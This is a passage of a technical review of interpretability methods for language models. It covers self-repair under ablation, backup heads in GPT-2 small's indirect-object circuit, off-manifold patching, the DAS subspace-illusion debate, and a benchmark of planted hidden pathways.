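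The second response came from some late MLPs that normally lower the score of the leading answer. They lowered it less when an earlier attention layer no longer raised that score. In the middle layers, the two responses together offset about 70% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial. For the same head, it varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the ablation even raised the correct answer's logit. In the final MLP layer, a few neurons provided much of the compensation, but they were not the same neurons on every prompt.

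Part of the apparent repair did not come from any head or MLP. The normalization before the unembedding divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything left counts for more. If no other component changes its output, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

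Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been repaired, although no other component's output has changed.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The rescaling also depends on the replacement value. Among the tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its largest direct effect, they found that the rescaling amplified the remaining logits on 91% with resampled activations, 99% with means and 100% with zeros. Freezing only the heads and MLPs would not reveal this effect, so a complete test has to freeze the normalization factor as well.

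### Ablating twice to find backups

A researcher who ablates components one at a time can easily miss a backup, because it may do little until the main component is gone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set of components $\mathcal{S}$. Their score for a candidate $u$ is the growth in its effect:

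$$\text{growth}(u) = E(d_{\text{removed}}) - E(d_{\text{intact}})$$

Here $d_{\text{intact}}$ is the change in all the logits from ablating $u$ in the intact model, and $d_{\text{removed}}$ is the change from ablating $u$ when $\mathcal{S}$ is already removed. The function $E$ measures the size of a change by taking the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, and averaging over prompts. Researchers can compute the score without specifying which answer is right.

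Gong and colleagues prove that tests of single components in the intact model can be unable to tell a backup from an irrelevant component. In their construction, $q$ is 1 while $\mathcal{S}$ is present and 0 once it is removed. A backup $b$ and an irrelevant component $n$ both have an activation of 1. The logits contain a fixed pattern $w$, multiplied by

$$q + (1-q)\,a_b$$

where $a_b$ is the backup's activation. While $q$ is 1, the multiplier is 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Ablating $b$ changes nothing, and neither does a small adjustment to it. The same is true of $n$, which does not appear in the formula. Any score based on a component's activation, its slope and the effect of ablating it alone must therefore rate the two equally. Once $\mathcal{S}$ is gone, ablating $b$ removes $w$, while ablating $n$ still changes nothing.

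Gong and colleagues present this as a result about self-repair, but their example is one of static redundancy. The multiplier is the formula for an OR gate, and the backup's activation is 1 throughout, so freezing it would make no difference. The argument still applies to self-repair, because a head that outputs zero until the name movers are ablated looks the same in the intact model as a head that always outputs zero. The example also shows that the co-ablation score cannot distinguish static redundancy from self-repair, which requires freezing the backup's activation.

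The paper's main experiment removes the three name movers from GPT-2 small by setting their outputs to zero. The table shows how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference.

| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Whole model, including MLPs and other terms | 2.57 | 2.29 |

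The ablation removed 2.52 of direct contribution, but the model's logit difference fell by only 0.28. The backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and that of the other 133 heads by 1.17, so the documented backups account for about half of the heads' response. The negative name movers may explain much of the rest, since they have less to suppress when the name movers stop copying "Mary", but the published figures do not separate their contribution from that of the other heads.

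Gong and colleagues then ranked the 141 remaining heads by their score and checked how high the eight documented backups ranked. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head once in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution score from the intact model | 0.665 |
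| Effect after removing the name movers, without subtracting the intact effect | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation after removing matched wrong sets | about 0.40 |

For the last row, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall change in the logits. Removing these sets did not expose the backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does. The ranking's AUC stayed between 0.961 and 0.974 with mean, resampled and random replacement values. Freezing the normalization factor raised it to 0.983, so rescaling does not explain the result either.

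Despite its AUC of 0.941, the ranking places only four of the eight backups among its top eight heads. The real backups are also less hidden than the one in the proof. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads without ablation, by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers' output across prompts, and reached an AUC of 0.93.

The freezing test gives better evidence of self-repair. With the name movers removed, holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the change in their outputs helps preserve the answer. But this drop is only about half of the 1.11 by which their direct contribution had grown, presumably because other components respond to the freezing.

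Freezing some other sets of eight heads lowered performance more. The drop was 0.90 for the top eight under co-ablation and 1.36 for the top eight under the best intact-model attribution score, although the second set contained none of the documented backups. Random sets gave an average drop of 0.27, with wide variation. The list of eight documented backups is clearly not a complete account of the compensation in this circuit.

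The evidence beyond this one circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of heads (name movers, S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads), using three prompt formats for each. They compared each head's co-ablation score with the loss from freezing that head. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.201). Even for the name movers, it was only 0.204.

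A score can work well for finding the eight labelled heads and still predict the order of all the heads badly, especially if most heads barely respond. The two measures also differ in that co-ablation picks up redundancy and any other growth in a head's effect, helpful or harmful, while freezing measures only how much a change in the head's output helps.

### Do the individual backups compensate?

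Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the same eight heads separately. They replaced each head's output with its activation on a pABC prompt, first with the name movers intact and then with the name movers replaced in the same way. The difference between the two effects is the cross-interaction between the head and the name movers. In the table, a positive effect means that the head's original output helps the right answer.

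| Head | Behaviour | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | +0.113 | +0.098 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | +0.110 | +0.127 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | +0.177 | +0.274 | +0.097 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | +0.052 | +0.312 | +0.260 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | +0.045 | +0.111 | +0.066 |
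| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and lowers its score | +0.336 | +0.364 | +0.028 |
| 11.2 | Attends to the first "John" and favours that name | −0.359 | +0.237 | +0.596 |

Three of the four heads that behave like name movers have about the same effect with or without the name movers, although these are the heads we would most expect to act as spares. Heads 11.2 and 10.2 change the most, and they don't behave like name movers. Head 11.2 hurts the right answer in the intact model but helps it after the ablation.

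The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Gong and colleagues mostly report totals for all eight backup heads, and as a group these heads clearly matter more once the name movers are removed. Zeroing all eight lowers the logit difference by 0.30 in the intact model and by 1.02 after the removal. The individual changes in the table also add up to an increase of about 1.06, although four fifths of it comes from two heads. Gong and colleagues describe only one backup individually, head 10.6, whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21. Among the heads that resemble name movers, it is also the only one whose effect clearly grows in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' test.

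The papers also measure different effects. The rise from 0.57 to 1.68 is a change in direct contribution, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure the total effect, which includes the responses of later components. A backup may write more of "Mary" into the residual stream while later heads and MLPs cancel the increase. Other backups may compensate when the researcher ablates the one under test. In either case, a head's direct contribution could grow while its total effect stays the same.

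The replacement value could matter too. A name mover set to zero copies no name, but one given its pABC activation will usually copy an unrelated name. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same task, and that the first to do it may also write a signal that it is done. If backups respond to the absence of that signal, zeroing the name movers would activate the backups, but making the name movers copy an unrelated name might not.

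Neither paper tests this explanation. Gong and colleagues tried resampled activations, but took them from ordinary sentences of the task and reported only how well the ranking recovered the backups. Measuring each head's direct and total effects with both replacement values would show how much of the disagreement is real. For now, the evidence supports compensation by a broad group of heads better than the idea that each of the eight is a spare name mover.

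### What a small ablation effect describes

Ablating the name movers lowers GPT-2 small's performance by only 0.28, although they contribute 2.52 in the intact model. The smaller figure reflects how well the model performs once its other heads have responded to the damage, not what the name movers do in the intact model. A transplant can still have a large effect in the same circuit, as denoising did for L9H9. If a component has a small ablation effect and a large transplant effect, the small ablation effect may therefore reflect the behavior of the damaged network rather than the component's role.

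McGrath and colleagues ask which is responsible for the answer, the component that normally produces it or the components that can replace it. This depends on what we want to know. To predict what happens if someone deletes the name movers, we should include the compensation, so ordinary ablation is the right test. To explain how the intact model reached its answer, we should measure the direct effect or freeze the components that respond to the ablation.

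Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about circuit searches, which only have to identify the components that matter. Self-repair is usually partial, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so the most important ones should still stand out. Components near the threshold for inclusion are more likely to be missed.

Static redundancy, a default answer, or a difference between level and contrast can also produce this pair of results, so researchers need to run the freezing test before they attribute the results to self-repair.

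### Can a transplant trigger compensation?

A transplant can also trigger compensation. McGrath et al. and Rushing and Nanda both observed self-repair after replacing activations with ones from other prompts, which is the same operation as noising. Later components receive a changed residual stream and may respond to it whether the new value is a zero or a real activation.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that some layers respond this way even when nobody intervenes. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in much of the network partly reversed what the previous layer had written. The effect was absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers.

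To test whether the next layer was responding to the previous one, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied the previous layer's output by factors from 0 to 2. The larger the output, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. When they removed the output altogether, the next layer's output often pointed partly in the same direction as the missing one, as in self-repair. The next layer also almost completely cancelled changes in some directions and reinforced changes in others by about half. The effect of a transplanted activation could therefore shrink or grow one layer later.

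Ablation and transplantation can still agree when a later component compensates. Suppose one component adds $x$ to the score and a later one subtracts 70% of whatever the first adds. Ablating the first lowers the score by $0.3x$, and transplanting its output into a run that lacks it raises the score by $0.3x$. Both tests understate the first component's direct effect by $0.7x$. They disagree when the compensation is one-sided, for example when a backup component becomes active after an ablation but does not counteract a transplant.

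Patrawala and colleagues caution that their most extreme scalings put the model in states that do not occur in ordinary use. Rushing and Nanda have the same concern about ablations in general, and suspect that some apparent self-repair is only a side effect of such states.

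## Activations the model never produces

Ablation and transplantation both overwrite part of a running model, so both can put it in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Such a state sometimes explains a puzzling result, and researchers often dismiss puzzling results for this reason. But the same objection applies to nearly every intervention on part of a model, so an unusual state alone is not enough to discredit a result.

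### Three ways of leaving the manifold

The *activation manifold* is the set of internal states that a model produces on ordinary inputs. Interpretability researchers use "manifold" loosely here, not in the geometric sense of a smooth surface. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, define it separately for each layer and class of inputs. When a patch is meant to make the model treat an input as class $K$, they call the patched activation *divergent* if it lies outside the set of activations that real inputs of class $K$ produce.

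A state can be unusual in three ways:

| What is unusual | Example from ablation | Example from transplantation |
|---|---|---|
| One component has a value it never takes | Setting a head's output to zero | Transplanting a difference between two inputs at several times its natural size |
| The component's value is natural but doesn't fit the rest of the run | Giving a head its output on a random prompt | Giving a name mover its output on a sentence with other names |
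| The coordinates within one activation don't fit together | Deleting one direction from a head's output | Copying one direction of an MLP's activation and leaving the others |

A plain transplant of a whole component gives it a natural value, because the donor run produced that value, but usually creates an unnatural combination of activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) describes a transplant that avoids this. If the prompts have the same length and the researcher copies the residual stream at every position of one layer, the later layers receive exactly what they received in the donor run. The model then always gives the donor's answer, so the researcher can't tell which part of the layer matters. Finding that out requires a smaller transplant, which mixes activations from the two runs.

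### Why partial patches leave the manifold

Suppose a layer's activation has two coordinates, and its natural values fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The donor's activation is (0.9, 0) and the receiver's is (0, 0.9), so both lie inside the disc. Copying the donor's first coordinate into the receiver gives (0.9, 0.9), whose distance from the origin is

$$\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 1.27$$

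The patched activation is outside the disc, although the model often produces each of its coordinates separately. Some patches stay inside the disc. For example, taking the first coordinate from (0.5, 0) and the second from (0, 0.5) gives (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from the origin.

Grant and colleagues prove that a set is safe for every such patch only if it contains every combination of its coordinates' natural values. Any such combination can be built by starting with one natural activation and replacing its coordinates one at a time with coordinates from others, so if every step stays in the set, the set must contain them all. A convex set with this property is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In any other convex set, patching between some pair of natural activations produces an unnatural one.

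The proof does not say how often this happens in practice, so Grant and colleagues measured three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- *Mean-difference patching* adds the average difference between two kinds of input to an activation.
- *Sparse autoencoders* replace an activation with a reconstruction built from a few learned signals.
- *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) trains a direction or subspace so that transplanting only that part of the activation produces the answer that a hypothesis predicts.

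Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far one cloud of points has to move to match another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. None of the methods was an ablation or a transplant of a whole component, so the measurements don't show whether ablation or transplantation causes more divergence. Grant and colleagues also warn that divergence alone doesn't invalidate a method.

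### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some departures from the activations a model produces do not affect later computation. If the next layer multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and $v$ is a vector for which $Wv = 0$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$. Such vectors form the *null space* of $W$. Later layers can also respond only to a coordinate's sign. Changing the coordinate from 3 to 1 then has no effect, even if 1 never occurs alongside the values of the other coordinates.

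Grant and colleagues call a departure *pernicious* when it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. They illustrate this with a network of three hidden units whose activations sum to a score. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. Each class contains two kinds of input. A researcher tries to turn class B into class A by adding the mean difference between the classes.

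| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, after the patch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, after the patch | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch changes the answer for both kinds of class-B input, but for the first kind the whole effect comes from unit 3, which never responds to a natural input. A researcher who only counted changed answers might conclude that they had found how the network recognizes class A.

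Grant and colleagues then moved the patched activations to the nearest weighted average of natural class-A activations. The score returned to zero, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the effect. This check is weaker than it looks because it compares one unnatural activation with another. Both patched activations move to the midpoint between the two class-A activations, and this midpoint also scores zero, but the network never produces it.

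A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a separate context signal can push the answer to a third class, C. The signal has to exceed 1.25 on natural inputs, but after the patch 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested the patch only with weak context signals would always see the expected answer, A.

Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. A change in the null space of $W$ doesn't affect the layer's output, but it changes the individual products of weights and activations that add up to that output, so it could mislead someone studying single weights.

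### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the best-known example of a hidden pathway. It shows that a transplant along one direction can succeed by combining two directions that have no effect when transplanted separately. The *disconnected* direction differs between the prompts but does not affect anything downstream. The *dormant* direction could change the output but has about the same value on both prompts.

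Their toy network turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Here $h_1$ is disconnected, $h_2$ is dormant and $h_3$ carries the signal. Suppose the receiver's input is 1 and the donor's is 5.

| Part transplanted | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
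| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal direction, (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The other diagonal, (1, −1, 0) | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

The donor and receiver differ by 4 in $h_1$ and not at all in $h_2$. A patch along the diagonal has to change both values equally, so it adds 2 to each. The change in $h_1$ has no effect, but $h_2$ is now 2, which raises the output to 5. This is the donor's answer, even though $h_3$, the only route the network normally uses, still has the receiver's value.

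The last row suggests a different interpretation, which Makelov and colleagues also discuss. The two diagonals have effects of +4 and −4, which cancel when both are transplanted, so we could say that the network has two active pathways that always offset each other, and that the patch separates them. The arithmetic is the same under both interpretations. Makelov and colleagues find the cancelling account implausible for real models because they expect such pairs in most MLP layers between two communicating components.

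Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) looked for the illusion in the indirect object task. In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads pass information to the name mover heads about whether the repeated name came first or second. MLP layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task. In the conference version of the paper, they used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The prompts in each pair differed only in the order of the first two names. A successful patch makes the model answer "John" instead of "Mary".

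| Part transplanted | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole activation of MLP 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that the layer's output matrix ignores eliminates most of the direction's effect. Transplanting the whole MLP activation even makes the model slightly more confident in "Mary". The direction in the residual stream passes the same tests.

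Both directions nevertheless have a larger effect than the whole activation that contains them. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as they do for the two diagonals. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation moves the output in the opposite direction. This can happen without a dormant pathway, because the usual DAS training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

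### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Natural activations vary in many directions, and there is no reason for all of this variation to lie outside the null space of the next matrix. A direction that represents a concept well may therefore have a disconnected part, which lies in that null space. Wu and colleagues regard a successful patch along such a direction as a discovery about the network.

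They support this with the toy network, where they apply the test to $h_3$, which both sides agree carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and their patch along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the correct direction. But the patch gives 1.8 because the vector is shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues define these patches with vectors of length 1, and at that length the patch gives 5 and $h_3$ passes.

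Even with the calculation corrected, the diagonal also passes the test. The toy network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part of any direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1), and the test can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one. It can distinguish them in GPT-2 small, where 768 dimensions remain.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about the experiments. The MLP direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but flipped only about 4% of answers, on a task where the model is right 91.6% of the time. With so few answers flipped, they would have concluded that DAS had found nothing there.

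They also criticize a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed the facts that GPT-2 XL recalled, such as the city where a landmark stands. The illusion was stronger in this experiment. The patches changed the recalled fact, but they stopped working once the researchers removed the disconnected part, and transplanting the whole MLP activation had very little effect. However, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that pair. A direction trained on one example may simply force one answer. Makelov and colleagues partly accept this point in the conference version, where they suggest that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

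The two sides partly agree. Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the indirect object task and again found that the residual stream after layer 8 carries the name order, while the MLP hardly does. Patching the residual stream there changed 70% of answers. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is an author of both the reply and the conference version. The two sides still disagree about whether a patch that works through a normally inactive pathway reveals something about the model, and how often patches work this way.

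Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common because an MLP's hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the residual stream, so its output matrix maps about three quarters of the hidden dimensions to zero. Directions in that part of the hidden space are disconnected from the MLP's output. Information in the residual stream also enters the MLP, where it can make activations differ between prompts along a disconnected direction. Another hidden direction can usually write the relevant signal back into the stream. Both kinds of direction are therefore common, but this doesn't show that researchers often combine them by accident.

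### A benchmark with planted pathways

In a real model nobody knows which successful patches worked through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, get around this by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each added unit computes

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all these prompts, and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes $x$ far enough along $u$ switches the unit on.

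Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and between "is" and "are". They ran each intervention with the pathways on and again with them off. If a patch produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, they labelled it a *wrong-mechanism success*.

Three of the four families of pathways drive at least one unit outside its natural range. The first uses a new unit, the second one existing neuron, and the third 64 existing neurons. The fourth family spreads its signal over 128 neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

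Their own detector, *Hidden-Pathway Contribution* (HPC), reruns the patched model while clamping later MLP neurons to the ranges they have on natural prompts with the same answer. It then measures how much of the answer's lead over the alternative disappears:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\; \text{lead} - \text{lead after clamping})}{\text{median natural lead}}$$

A variant first moves the later activations towards nearby natural ones, which can reveal unusual combinations. The table shows how well each detector separated successes produced by the wrong mechanism from genuine ones. Scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each range covers all models and tasks.

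| Detector | A unit leaves its natural range | Only the combination is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance, scaled by natural variation | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' algorithm | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC with clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with projection and clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

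Distance from the manifold of natural activations is often worse than guessing at detecting when a patch works through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen suggest that this is because a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the model's decision through a hidden pathway, whereas a genuine success may need a larger change. Grant and colleagues' algorithm does better on the easier pathways because it adds the unnatural part of a patch to other natural activations and checks whether the output changes.

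The high HPC scores in the middle column follow partly from how Liu and Chen defined the correct label. When the pathway consists of new silent units, clamping them to their natural range switches them off, which is almost the same as that definition. The scores also depend on how they are averaged. For new units in GPT-2 on the pronoun task, HPC with clamping falls from 0.83 to 0.70 when Liu and Chen pool all interventions instead of averaging over configurations. The right-hand column is the better test, and no detector works reliably there. On the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, the best score is 0.55.

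The benchmark also bears on the dispute about DAS, because it shows that DAS will use a hidden pathway if that is easier than using the model's own mechanism. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the easier pathways, those pathways supplied most of the answer's lead in 81–100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task. The share was at most 7% on verb agreement in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong. A high success rate doesn't rule out that DAS used a hidden pathway.

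Planted pathways can't show how common natural ones are, so Liu and Chen also applied HPC to the unmodified models and counted the cases where clamping removed more than a typical natural lead. They found none among successful transplants of a whole activation, and at most 0.8% among the successes of mean-difference patching and DAS. When they kept DAS from using the main directions of natural variation, 119 successes in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious across several tests, including 49 of 154 in one test on verb agreement.

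This is evidence against a widespread problem with pathways that drive single neurons outside their range. It provides little evidence about unusual combinations of activations that are each within range, because the check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases of that kind, compared with 80–94% of the easier ones.

### Is an off-manifold result an artifact?

The argument for discarding an off-manifold result has three premises:

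1. The intervention put the model in a state that ordinary inputs never produce.
2. The measured effect depends on that departure.
3. The researcher's claim is about how the model works on ordinary inputs.

Together these do undermine the result as evidence for the claim, but researchers often establish only that the state was unusual.

It is hard to prove that a model never produces a given state, because a researcher can compare it only with the states produced by a sample of inputs. Liu and Chen estimate natural ranges from prompts built on a few templates, and other text might well produce values outside them. An experiment may also require an unusual state. If two heads always vary together, a researcher can tell which of them affects the answer only by creating a combination that never occurs naturally.

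The toy network shows why we must check whether a patch's effect comes from its departure from the manifold. The network's natural states have the form $(x, 0, x)$. Patching along the diagonal gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and patching the genuine signal gives $(1, 0, 5)$, both of which are off the manifold. Only the copied values are guaranteed to be on it, although Wu and colleagues write that interchange interventions stay on the manifold by construction. The genuine patch is still sound because its mismatch is between $h_1$ and $h_3$, and the output ignores $h_1$. The diagonal patch fails to show the normal mechanism because its whole effect comes from a nonzero $h_2$, which never occurs naturally. We can see this difference only by looking at how the network uses the patched state downstream.

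The main disagreement is about whether the claim concerns ordinary inputs. On one view, an intervention reveals the function that the network computes over all possible internal states. The weights determine an output for each of these states, so an off-manifold patch measures the function correctly. Wu and colleagues come close to this view when they describe well-supported examples of the illusion as evidence of latent causal structure.

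Knowing that a subspace can control the model is useful for editing and steering. Makelov and colleagues prove that, for each of their fact patches, a small change to the MLP's weights would have the same effect on the layer's output at the patched token. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it. Liu and Chen accept that unusual activity may not matter if the claim is only that a subspace can control the model.

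The opposing view is that we should explain how the model produces its answers on real inputs. If a pathway is inactive on every sentence in the indirect object task, it contributes nothing to the choice of "Mary", however strongly a patch can activate it. This view is right for explaining ordinary behaviour. The patch still has a real effect, but it is a mistake to attribute the model's normal answers to the pathway.

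Ablation and transplantation both usually put the model in unnatural states, so when they disagree about a component, this alone doesn't tell us which result to distrust. We need evidence that one of the effects depends on activity that doesn't occur in natural runs.

### What the remedies miss

The simplest precaution is to use *matched donors*, prompts that differ from the receiver only in the feature under study. This keeps mismatches small but doesn't prevent the illusion, which Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small using prompts that differed only in the order of two names. Matched donors also hide anything a component contributes equally on both prompts.

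Distance checks take little enough compute to run on every patch. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, flags patched activations with a large Mahalanobis distance. It labels them harmless if their effect is small and pernicious if it is large. A component that truly controls the answer also has a large effect, so the "pernicious" label can't separate right mechanisms from wrong ones. After a transplant of a whole component, the activation at that site is natural by definition, so a check there can't detect a mismatch with the rest of the run.

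Learned models of activations have a similar limitation. Liu and Chen describe a method by Luo and colleagues that trains a diffusion model, a type of system often used to generate images, on a language model's activations, then uses it to move altered activations back towards the learned manifold. The corrected activation may look natural but still belong to a different input from the one the other components are processing. The correction also changes the intervention, so if the effect is weaker afterwards, the correction may have removed an artifact or part of the real signal.

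Grant and colleagues try to prevent divergence while DAS is training. For each patched activation $\hat{h}$, they average natural activations that have the features the patch should produce. They call this average $h_{CL}$ and add a penalty for differing from it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL})$$

The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{DAS} + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{CL}$, where $\epsilon$ weights the penalty $\mathcal{L}_{CL}$. In a 7-billion-parameter model, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. On artificial data, training with a version of the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to new classes.

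The penalty reduces all divergence, including the harmless kind. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that hidden pathways may remain despite it. Its target can also be unnatural. In their three-unit example, the average of the class-A activations receives the score for class B.

Another approach is to choose parts of an activation that can vary independently. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) searches for subspaces that carry little information about one another, so that values from different inputs can combine more or less freely. This addresses mismatches between parts of one activation, but not mismatches between that activation and other positions or information that bypasses the component.

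Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream instead of the inside of an MLP, because information at the patched position can't bypass the patch. However, later layers can still read the receiver's values at other positions.

Liu and Chen's penalty instead discourages DAS from producing later MLP activity that is unusual for the intended answer. In GPT-2 on the pronoun task, it cut the share of successes that depended mainly on the easier planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes still came mainly from planted pathways. The penalty helps DAS select the natural mechanism when it is available, but it can't reveal that the search excludes that mechanism.

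## Experiments that apply both interventions to the same component

Several recent studies have applied an ablation and a transplant to the same component on the same prompts. Guo, Du and Chen's *Beyond Importance* treats the gap between the two results as a measure of what the component does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, took attention heads that a model needs for a task and tried to use their activations to carry the task into another prompt. Both studies found large disagreements between the two interventions. Some of these would appear even in a model whose components' effects on the score simply add up, so we have to compare the results with that baseline before treating them as evidence of distinct roles.

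### Swapping against zeroing

Guo and colleagues distinguish two roles. A *content channel* carries information about the particular prompt, so replacing its activation with one from another prompt disrupts the model's prediction. A *substrate* supplies something the model needs on any prompt, so the disruption comes from removing its activation instead. They intervene on the output of a whole attention or MLP layer at the final token, where the model predicts the answer. GPT-2 small has 24 such layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately.

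For each prompt, they run a *swap* and a zero ablation. The swap is a transplant from a donor drawn from the ten most similar prompts, where similarity depends on the model's score and on how much each layer contributes to it. The score $Y$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. They summarize each intervention by its average squared effect:

$$ST_{\text{swap}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2\right]}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)} \qquad\qquad ST_{\text{zero}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - Y_{\text{zero}})^2\right]}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}$$

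The two indices adapt Sobol's method, which divides the variance of an output among the inputs that produce it. The layer counts as a content channel if their difference, $\delta = ST_{\text{swap}} - ST_{\text{zero}}$, is positive, and as a substrate if it is negative.

The experiment used 500 prompt pairs for each of three tasks, including factual recall. When GPT-2 small reads "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", its top answer is "Yahoo". Replacing the first MLP layer's output with its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" pushed "Yahoo" down to 95th place. Over all 500 pairs, this MLP had the highest swap index of the 24 layers, at 0.181. That was about four times the index of attention layer 9 (0.044) and 2.31 times the MLP's own zero index. Standard scores rank the same MLP much lower. It is 9th by zero ablation, 11th by its direct contribution to the logits and 13th by AtP*, a fast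 estimate of patching effects.

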